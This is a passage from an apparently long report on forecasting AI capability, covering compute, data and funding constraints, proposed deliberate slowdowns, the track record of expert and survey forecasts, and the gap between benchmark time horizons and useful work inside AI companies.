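Data is harder to forecast, because researchers keep finding ways around shortages. In Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the gains from better data came from collecting text more broadly and filtering it better. But their experiments used at most 10^19 calculations each, and training runs that small use only a small fraction of the text that exists. The result is good evidence that data quality can keep improving, but we can learn little from it about what happens when a company has used up the good text.

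Funding affects both chips and power, and the timing of changes in funding is the hardest to predict. The Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American share index, fell 5.5% on 5 November 2026. Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending and whether the midterm elections would slow data-centre construction. Later that month the Bank of England warned that borrowing for AI was adding to risks in the financial system. According to Reuters, the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, and the Bank thought the complexity of AI financing made stress in one area more likely to spread.

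This means that continued growth in compute depends on the confidence of lenders and shareholders, though it isn't evidence that the models have stopped improving. Nobody can predict when lenders and shareholders will lose confidence, but it is easier to estimate how long the loss would take to affect the models. Chips already installed keep running after a crash, so the next models would probably arrive roughly as planned, and the effect would fall mostly on the ones after them.

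### Deliberate slowdowns

Developers could also choose to slow down. Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to support this. As Kaplan summarises the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan is keen to work on shared measures but lists drawbacks of using loss as the limit. Lorica describes two of these drawbacks, which are that companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning and that they could use the wait to find better ways to train.

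OpenAI's models kept improving during the years when its loss was flat, so a limit on loss alone could create a plateau in loss while capability kept rising. If companies then crossed the limit and applied everything they had learned while waiting, loss would fall steeply. Whether companies will agree to limits is a political question, and political forecasts about AI have a poor record.

### How less compute becomes less capability

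Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a shortage of compute would do to time horizons. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, so a slowdown in compute reduces both factors. Because compute and horizons had both grown at steady rates, Whitfill and colleagues concluded that the two rates are proportional:

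future horizon growth = past horizon growth × (future compute growth / past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, horizon growth also halves, so a four-month doubling time becomes eight months. The horizon would then grow 1.7-fold in six months instead of 2.8-fold, and 23-fold in three years instead of 512-fold. The six-month effect on the coding team would be smaller than these figures suggest, because companies need time to turn new compute into finished models.

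The proportionality holds only if the horizon follows a power law in training compute when the algorithms stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two families of downloadable models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ mainly in size. The relationship was close to a power law over about four orders of magnitude of compute, though it levelled off somewhat at the top. They considered the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

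Applied to OpenAI's projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, the formula puts a one-month horizon at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it comes seven years later than the simple trend implied. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens at the slower rate.

Horizons have grown faster since then. If they double every four months from late 2025, models would reach a one-month horizon at 50% success around August 2027, before the projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would still delay harder milestones.

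The model also assumes that compute, rather than research labour, limits the improvement of algorithms, so it rules out AI speeding up its own development without more compute. Anthropic's training compute did not grow faster during the speed-up that METR estimated in 2026, so horizon growth may already have stopped tracking compute growth. If AI systems can do much of the research, a chip shortage would delay progress by less than Whitfill and colleagues calculated, though the AI systems would still need chips to run experiments.

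## How forecasts of AI capability have turned out

Since 2022, several groups have collected dated forecasts of AI progress and later scored them. Most were too low, but some were almost exactly right. The type of question explains a good part of the difference.

### Benchmark scores a year ahead

At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited people to forecast what AI would do in 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, reports that most participants came through AI Digest's newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience of AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group probably expected faster progress than most of the experts a builder might ask.

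| Benchmark | What it tests | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software issues | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard maths with checkable answers | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

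On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the code the model starts with, and 1 matches a human expert's solution. The survey's starting scores include o3's, which OpenAI announced while the survey was open. About two-thirds of the forecasters answered after the announcement, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. Before the announcement, the best scores were 55% on SWE-bench Verified and 2% on FrontierMath.

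The median forecast was more accurate on all five benchmarks than a guess that nothing would change, which is the easiest baseline to beat. On Cybench, where the forecast did worst, it was off by 20 points, while the no-change guess was off by 47. On SWE-bench Verified the forecast was only slightly more accurate, with an error of 7 points against 9.

Epoch AI looked for reasons in the few dozen explanations that forecasters wrote. Some who underestimated Cybench scores had not extrapolated from past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing high hacking scores because they feared scrutiny. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters expected scores to rise quickly towards the maximum, because developers were competing hard on that benchmark and scores often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale.

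The results used to judge the forecasts are a little uncertain. The RE-Bench figure covers only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. A forecast of 66% would have gone from nearly exact to more than six points too low without any change in the models.

Survey respondents also estimated how likely OpenAI was to raise its own danger ratings for its models. Their median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The estimates have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time, although three related questions are weak evidence. Many forecasters had doubted that a model could give people without expertise meaningful help with the chemical, biological, radiological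 and nuclear threats. The survey's forecasts of company revenue and public concern were also far from the actual results.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which produced scattered estimates of extinction risk, 169 experts and superforecasters also forecast nearer events. Superforecasters are people selected for an excellent record on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions. The organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, scored the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved and summarised the results in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Forecasters did badly on four of the AI questions. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

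| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The four outcomes were far from independent, because all of them depended on language models improving faster than people expected, so it is fairer to count them as one large surprise. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures a chance of about one in 500.

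The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so general scepticism about technology doesn't explain the error. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The questions favored these rules, since many concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule, though not trend extrapolation.

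Accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on long-term risks. Similarly, in AI Digest's survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later. A builder therefore can't identify the best forecaster of next year's models by asking people when they expect human-level AI.

### LEAP, the expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) every month. The panel has more than 330 computer scientists, industry experts, economists and policy specialists, plus 60 superforecasters, according to the institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Members of the public answer the same questions for comparison.

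Most of LEAP's deadlines are still ahead, but AI has already overtaken some of its forecasts. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

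The jump in score looks like five years of progress in a few weeks, but the test had only 15 problems, so each was worth almost 7 points. A reader commented that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, including just two that no earlier model had solved. The experts' forecasts were still much too low, but the jump in score exaggerates how much the models improved.

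In the eighth wave of the LEAP survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts and superforecasters predicted the longest 80% time horizon that AI would reach by the end of the year. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and their median forecasts were 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

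The panel's next milestone may come early too. The median expert gave an even chance that a model would have an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings above the Mythos figure. If the horizon doubles every four to seven months, models would reach eight hours between autumn 2026 and early 2027.

LEAP sets a much higher bar for artificial general intelligence (AGI). An AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming they do, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039, and the superforecasters' date was 2047.

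Expert forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive have changed little, although the definitions vary. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median of about 2040 to 2050 from a poll first published in 2014. The median in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which notes that different wordings produce very different dates. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation rather than every task, the median was 2116.

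Answers to LEAP's AGI question are partly forecasts of opinion, because the question is about when a panel will agree on something. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes how the wording of one LEAP question led to misreported results.

Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, panel experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Superforecasters raised theirs from 7.50 to 7.89. Later waves were about AI's effects on society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes wave 9, which covered catastrophes and cybercrime. Wave 10 covered possible benefits of rapid progress, such as a ten-year rise in life expectancy. Nobody will be able to score most of those answers for years.

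### Forecasts by people who follow AI closely

Cotra came third out of the 421 people in AI Digest's survey but badly underestimated progress the next year. In January 2026, Cotra forecast a 24-hour time horizon by the end of the year, but by 5 March thought that was much too low. Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of METR's 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra now guessed that the time horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year, though it might not be possible to measure.

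Fitting a bell curve on a logarithmic scale to Cotra's January range of 15 to 40 hours gives less than a 1% chance of exceeding 100 hours. So if the March guess is right, the January range was both too low and too narrow.

In January, Cotra also described ten tasks, giving AI an 80% chance of being able to do each of five that year and a 20% chance for each of five harder ones. In a review in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), she wrote that by 13 August AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks: playing Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. It was nowhere near able to organise a 100-guest wedding, another of the ten. Overall, she judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than expected.

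Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including Todd's own as a LEAP panelist. Todd had expected the best FrontierMath score to be 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, but it was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. For three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the result fell within the stated range or seemed likely to. The other two forecasts were much too low. By Todd's ranking, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it somewhat less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

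AI progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the *AI 2027* scenario predicted, according to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), which compared the scenario's figures for that year with what happened. At that rate, a year of the scenario would take about 18 months. After getting more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo revised the estimate to about 75%, or 16 months per scenario year.

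Results for individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Time horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as the model behind the scenario predicted, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve on the scenario's published chart, which contained an error. The 65% figure is an average across categories of prediction. Averaging the individual predictions instead gave 75%, even before the revision.

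The *State of AI Report*, an annual review of the field, has the longest forecasting record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which the following edition grades. Of the 69 predictions graded, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed (State of AI Report, 2026). The predictions carry no probabilities, so nobody can compute a Brier score or check their calibration. The 48% hit rate could be excellent or poor, depending on how unlikely the events were.

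Many of the predictions that missed came true later. In 2023, for instance, the report predicted that some group would spend over $1 billion training a single model within a year, which happened after that deadline. Counting partial successes as half, its predictions scored 75% on companies' products and behaviour, 63% on research, and 38% each on geopolitics and investment, though it made only four predictions on each of the last two.

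### Mathematics

In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath was within a point of the result. Forecasts about unsolved problems were far less accurate. In a December 2024 survey, over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a problem like one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Their median estimate was about 2054, according to Todd.

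Less than two years later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. The solution reportedly took as many as 10,000 AI agents and many millions of dollars' worth of computing (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). Todd notes that by October, AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

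LEAP's panelists had been only slightly closer. In August and September 2025, the median expert gave a 10% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), those with low forecasts often thought that such problems needed a kind of creativity that language models lacked. They also pointed out that people had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years.

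At a rate of one solution every 25 years, the chance of at least one between the survey and the end of 2030 is about 19%, almost exactly the experts' median. The match may be a coincidence, but someone who expected AI to do no better than mathematicians had would give roughly the same forecast.

High forecasters relied more on a statement that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made in January 2025. He said the company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, perhaps within a year and a half. The problem was later reported to be Navier–Stokes. A different company solved it about 20 months after the statement.

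The rules for resolving the question make these forecasts harder to score. LEAP counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does, and the Clay Institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, told the Forecasting Research Institute that this was why he gave just 2% for 2027. He will score well on that question even though AI solved the problem in 2026, and the experts' 10% will look too high. Someone who took that 10% as an estimate of what AI would be able to do would have underestimated AI, and would then wrongly conclude from the scoring that the estimate had been too high.

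By spring 2026, people who looked at recent results could make much better forecasts. After AI disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry, a mathematician predicted in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that no plateau was coming and that AI would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected. This proved correct within a few months.

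### Predictions that came too soon

AI researchers also have a long history of the opposite mistake, expecting progress too soon. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's founders, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new theorem. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Simon and Newell had impressive early programs but no measured trend to extrapolate, so they were guessing how far a first success was from a distant goal. The researchers who said 2054 had to make the same kind of guess.

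Some recent predictions have also failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026. Only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The misses included Dario Amodei of Anthropic's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year.

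The site also marks Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025 as a miss. That depends on what counts as joining, since large numbers of programmers were paying for coding agents that year. Five predictions chosen for being prominent are a poor sample of what company leaders say. Todd's rule of thumb is that what these leaders promised in six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months. A builder who took the promises literally would have expected new capabilities up to a year too early, while one who relied on the LEAP experts' date for LiveCodeBench would have expected that result five years too late.

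### Why forecasts missed

Todd attributes many of the low forecasts to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether the faster rate that began in 2024 would last. Todd's forecasts therefore often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Suppose time horizons had been doubling every seven months and might now be doubling every four. Over 18 months, the slow rate multiplies the horizon by 6 and the fast rate by 23. Someone who averages the two rates expects a factor of 12, about half the growth if the fast trend continues.

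Averaging two trends is reasonable when either could be right, but it guarantees some error, and the error has the same direction on every question that depends on the trend. If a forecaster makes 20 such forecasts and all are too low, a single mistake about the trend may explain them all.

Another cause is treating percentage points as equal steps. Todd had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The curve that Ho and colleagues use to relate capability to benchmark scores has this property. If each model improves on the last by the same amount, scores might run 2%, 5%, 13%, 29%, 53%, 75%, 89%. Someone who sees the first three scores and keeps adding the latest gain of 8 points would predict 21% and then 29%, but the next two scores are 29% and 53%. But the curve helps only if the forecaster is right about where it levels off,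 and people who expected SWE-bench Verified to follow such a curve to about 90% predicted too high a score.

Outdated starting figures also made some forecasts less accurate. Some respondents to AI Digest's survey reasoned from a score of 55% on SWE-bench Verified when o3 had already reached 71.7%. This was partly because the survey's own reference figure was out of date for several weeks. The survey's revenue question also used an old figure. If a quantity doubles every four months, treating a four-month-old figure as current halves the forecast for every future date, even when the growth rate is right.

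LEAP's time-horizon forecast had the same problem, and there it was harder to avoid. Claude Mythos Preview already existed in April 2026, but the latest published measurement was 1.5 hours, so the panelists were partly forecasting how METR would work through its backlog. The coding team can reduce this error with little effort by trying the newest model on its customers' sessions instead of waiting for a published score.

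### Whether the record is biased towards low forecasts

Some of the evidence that people underestimate AI comes from checking forecasts before their deadlines. A forecast that models will reach 24 hours by December can prove too low in March, but it can't prove too high until December. Someone who reviews a balanced set of such forecasts halfway through the year will therefore find underestimates and unresolved questions, but no overestimates. Todd's review in October, Cotra's in March and August, and the early verdicts on LEAP all have this bias. AI Digest's survey and the State of AI Report don't, because their forecasts were checked after the deadlines, and their results are more mixed.

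Forecasters also tend to ask about tasks that are easy to specify, so that someone can judge the outcome. Cotra notes that such tasks are also easier for AI systems. The wedding, the only task on Cotra's list that was clearly far out of reach, mostly involved negotiating and coordinating with people. A record with more tasks like that would probably contain fewer underestimates.

People who review AI forecasts often have a stake in the result. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, the State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a real possibility. They all publish enough detail for others to check their work, and Lifland and Kokotajlo judged their own scenario unfavorably. But people whose forecasts turned out badly have less reason to write a review.

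The most serious limitation is that the recent forecasts all cover the same few years. Progress sped up in 2024, so most earlier forecasts were too low. If it had slowed down, the same people using the same methods would have predicted too much progress, as they did with hydrogen. The record is therefore a stronger reason to widen the range of the next forecast than to raise the middle of it, particularly since forecasters such as Todd say they have already switched to the faster trend.

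### Accuracy by horizon and type of question

Comparing how long people expected to wait with how long they waited puts different kinds of forecast on one scale.

| What people forecast | Expected wait | Actual wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 on RE-Bench (AI Digest survey) | 1 year | About 1 year |
| 88% on SWE-bench Verified (AI Digest survey) | 1 year | More than 1 year |
| A year of progress in *AI 2027* | 1 year | About 16 months |
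| 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (LEAP experts) | 5 years | Weeks |
| 97% on FrontierMath (Todd) | About 5 years | Over a year (94% after about 1 year) |
| A problem like a Millennium Prize Problem (AI researchers) | About 30 years | Under 2 years |
| A computer as chess champion (Simon and Newell) | 10 years | 39 years |

One-year forecasts of benchmark scores were usually close enough to be useful. The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was within 13 points of the actual score on three of the four percentage benchmarks and almost exact on RE-Bench. LEAP's one-year forecasts did worse, partly because of outdated measurements.

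Forecasts of when AI would reach a distant level were unreliable, with errors of years or decades in both directions. The table probably makes recent forecasts look worse than they were as a group, because five-year forecasts from 2025 that are too optimistic won't fail until 2030. Forecasts of named milestones were less accurate than forecasts of scores, even over similar periods. In 2025, people could extrapolate FrontierMath scores, but they had no series of measurements that tracked progress toward solving a Millennium problem.

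The coding team's question is closer to the kind that forecasters answer well, because it looks six months ahead, recent models provide comparable results, and the team can combine several people's estimates. Experts' forecasts of when AI will be able to do something dangerous are less reliable. If their median is five years away, an official should still have a plan in case it happens next year.

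## From test scores to useful work

Forecasters predicted several of 2025's benchmark scores to within a few points, but the coding team can't tell from a score whether a model will do its customers' work. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the time horizon in March 2025, they noted that AI agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as that of a remote executive assistant. They thought capabilities were clearly rising fast in some sense, but weren't sure how this corresponded to real-world impact.

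### Why tests favour tasks a computer can check

Testing an AI system takes a lot of grading. METR has each model attempt every task in its set six times, which comes to about 1,000 attempts per model. At an hour each, grading them would take one person six months of full-time work, so METR uses self-contained tasks with clear success criteria that a program can check.

Most jobs are messier than benchmark tasks. Employees rely on earlier conversations and unwritten knowledge, they have to deal with other people, and often no program can check whether they did well. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. METR also found that many code changes that pass SWE-bench's tests would not be accepted by the projects they were written for, a finding linked in its *Progress Report* (2026).

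Reinforcement learning needs automatic checks even more than testing does. The model attempts a problem many times, something grades each attempt, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. If a developer needed a million grades, reviewers paid $50 an hour who spent ten minutes on each attempt would cost over $8 million, while a program would cost very little. For a task such as choosing a research direction, grading might also take months, and experts might disagree about the grade.

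The tasks that are easiest to put in a test are also the easiest to train on. Scores on these tasks can therefore rise faster than general ability at work, even if no developer trains on the test itself.

Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on the model's strong result at speeding up the training of a small language model, and on information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

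### Tests of judgment

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported results on tasks that call for judgment, including designing evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Newsroom America, summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a competent design isn't always worth using. In another test, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

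Models therefore seem to be getting better at judgment too, but two grades expressed in words, a year apart, aren't enough to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish. Even if forecasts of coding scores are accurate, someone building a product that depends on judgment has no good trend to extrapolate.

### The dispute over time horizons inside companies

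In late 2026, OpenAI and Google published data on how well agents do the work their own staff give them. OpenAI's figures are in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), and Google's are in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report in which the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI research.

Naam compared time horizons from this data with those extrapolated from METR's chart and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). All figures below are for an 80% success rate. The first row is Naam's 26.7-hour estimate for the best model on 1 September divided by the ratios in the third row.

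| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon on internal work | About 12 minutes | About 9 minutes |
| Extrapolated horizon of comparable models ÷ internal horizon | 33 | 41 |
| Extrapolated horizon of the best model ÷ internal horizon | 133 | 177 |
| Horizon in the *AI 2027* scenario ÷ internal horizon | 111 | 114 |

Systems that have produced new mathematics can still have a horizon of only twelve minutes at 80% success, because an agent can finish some three-day tasks and still fail too many half-hour ones. In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

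OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the assigned tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Success depends heavily on the kind of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models, so an average across both kinds of task is a poor guide to how agents will do on either.

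One of Naam's three objections to the comparison is that the ECI might not be the right index for estimating time horizons. The conversion is rough, but a factor of 33 is about five doublings. At 5 ECI points per doubling, the index would have to be off by 25 points to explain that gap, which is more than the whole rise from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2. METR's direct measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, which doesn't use the ECI, is 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% success, about 15 times OpenAI's internal figure.

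Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead. This could explain part of the 133-fold gap, which compares OpenAI's internal horizon with the best model from any company, but not the 33-fold gap, which uses models matched to OpenAI's. Anthropic's agents might still do much better at Anthropic's own work, but the company hasn't published comparable data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate is about well-specified tasks, so it doesn't settle the question.

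The objection about impossible tasks is more serious. Researchers sometimes assign work that nobody could complete, such as getting a wrong idea to work. METR's set should contain few such tasks, since people have completed most of the tasks in it. Suppose 15% of the tasks at OpenAI are impossible. To succeed at 80% of all tasks, an agent must then succeed at 94% of the possible ones, which means odds of 16 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. If the odds of success halve each time task length doubles, as they roughly did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon would be a quarter as long as it would be if every task were possible. If 20% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete every possible task to reach 80%.

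These assumptions fit OpenAI's figures quite well. An agent with a 50% horizon of 3.4 hours on the possible tasks would finish about 46% of all tasks that take just under three hours, and would have an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes. Impossible tasks could therefore account for a factor of four, reducing the 33-fold gap to about eight, though the fit doesn't establish that 15% is the right share.

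The rest could come from a difference in whose time is measured. METR's task lengths are for newcomers, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on some issues. OpenAI's are for its own researchers, who presumably know the code. If the ratio is similar at OpenAI, a task that takes a researcher 12 minutes could take an outsider one to three and a half hours. The models may then be about as capable as METR's tests suggest, and the mistake would be to read the time horizon as hours of an experienced employee's work. METR warns against reading it that way, and expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

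### Whether the gap is growing

A builder could allow for a constant gap fairly easily. If horizons double every four months, a 33-fold gap is a delay of about 20 months. The dates roughly match this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes on METR's tasks in February 2025, and OpenAI's agents were at about 12 minutes on internal work in autumn 2026.

Naam argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon lengthened much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. If that continues, the delay will also grow, and forecasts of scores will become less and less useful to anyone who cares about real work. METR's comparison of subject areas is more encouraging, because horizons differed in length but grew along similar exponential trends.

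Four months is a short period, and the tasks may have changed during it. OpenAI reported in September that agents were handling increasingly complex work. Suppose agents' success rate on three-hour tasks rises from 80% to 90% for routine ones and from 30% to 45% for unusual ones. If researchers respond by reducing the share of routine tasks they assign to agents from 70% to 30%, the overall success rate falls from 65% to about 59%, even though the agents improved at both kinds. A company could check for this by having new agents redo a fixed sample of old tasks.

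### When an agent that often fails saves time

An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using. Let t be the time a person needs for a task, p the chance that the agent succeeds, and c the time it takes to hand over the task and check the result. If the person redoes every failed task from scratch, delegating saves time on average when

c < p × t

For a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, using an agent saves time only if handing over the task and checking the result take less than about 83 minutes. If they take 20 minutes, the person spends 117 minutes on average instead of 180. If they take 90 minutes, the average is 187 minutes, so using the agent wastes time. Agents are better at tasks that are easy to check, and their failures on those tasks also waste less of the person's time.

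People can badly misjudge how much AI speeds up their work. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced open-source developers and randomly decided, for each of 246 tasks in projects they knew well, whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Afterwards, they still believed AI had reduced their working time by about 20%.

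That result is now out of date, and METR's follow-up suggests that newer models speed developers up materially. But METR no longer considers this kind of trial reliable, because some developers declined to take part or left out work that they expected AI to speed up. If AI halves the time a developer needs for half of their tasks and makes no difference to the rest, a trial that omits the first half will show no benefit. Many developers also run several agents at once, so the time spent on one task no longer clearly measures productivity.

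METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids some of these problems. All participants had AI and worked on the same task, speeding up a script that further trains a model. METR randomly assigned them to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. However, run time is easy to measure, and the newer model may help less with work that is harder to check.

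### Where usefulness grew faster than expected

The Remote Labor Index is evidence against the view that usefulness is rising slowly. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and counts how often evaluators consider the result at least as good as a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Anyone who planned in 2025 on agents remaining useless for freelance work would have been badly wrong 13 months later.

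These projects include work whose quality a program can't easily judge, so the increase isn't limited to automatically checked tasks. The best model still fell short on almost 59% of the projects. Freelancers usually work from a brief and start out knowing little about the client's business, so the index is a better guide to commissioned work than to the job of someone who has spent years on the same code.

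Revenue also grew much faster than people expected. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast was that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025. The actual figure was $30.4 billion, according to Epoch AI. Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a year, so the companies took in less than that during 2025.

The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The old figure therefore accounts for roughly half of the error in proportional terms, and the rest came from actual growth being 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

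Customers' spending is good evidence that they find AI useful for something, though some may be paying to experiment. It doesn't show that AI can do whole jobs, because customers can avoid giving it tasks it does badly.

The same forecasters overestimated public concern. Their median forecast was that 2% of Americans would name computers or technological advancement as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025, but the figure rose only from about 0.4% to 0.6%. Some who predicted more than 5% had expected effects on jobs and worries about safety to attract much more attention. Forecasters can underestimate how much people will pay for AI while overestimating how much they will worry about it, so it is risky to treat social impact as one quantity that rises with test scores.

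### Which way forecasts of usefulness err

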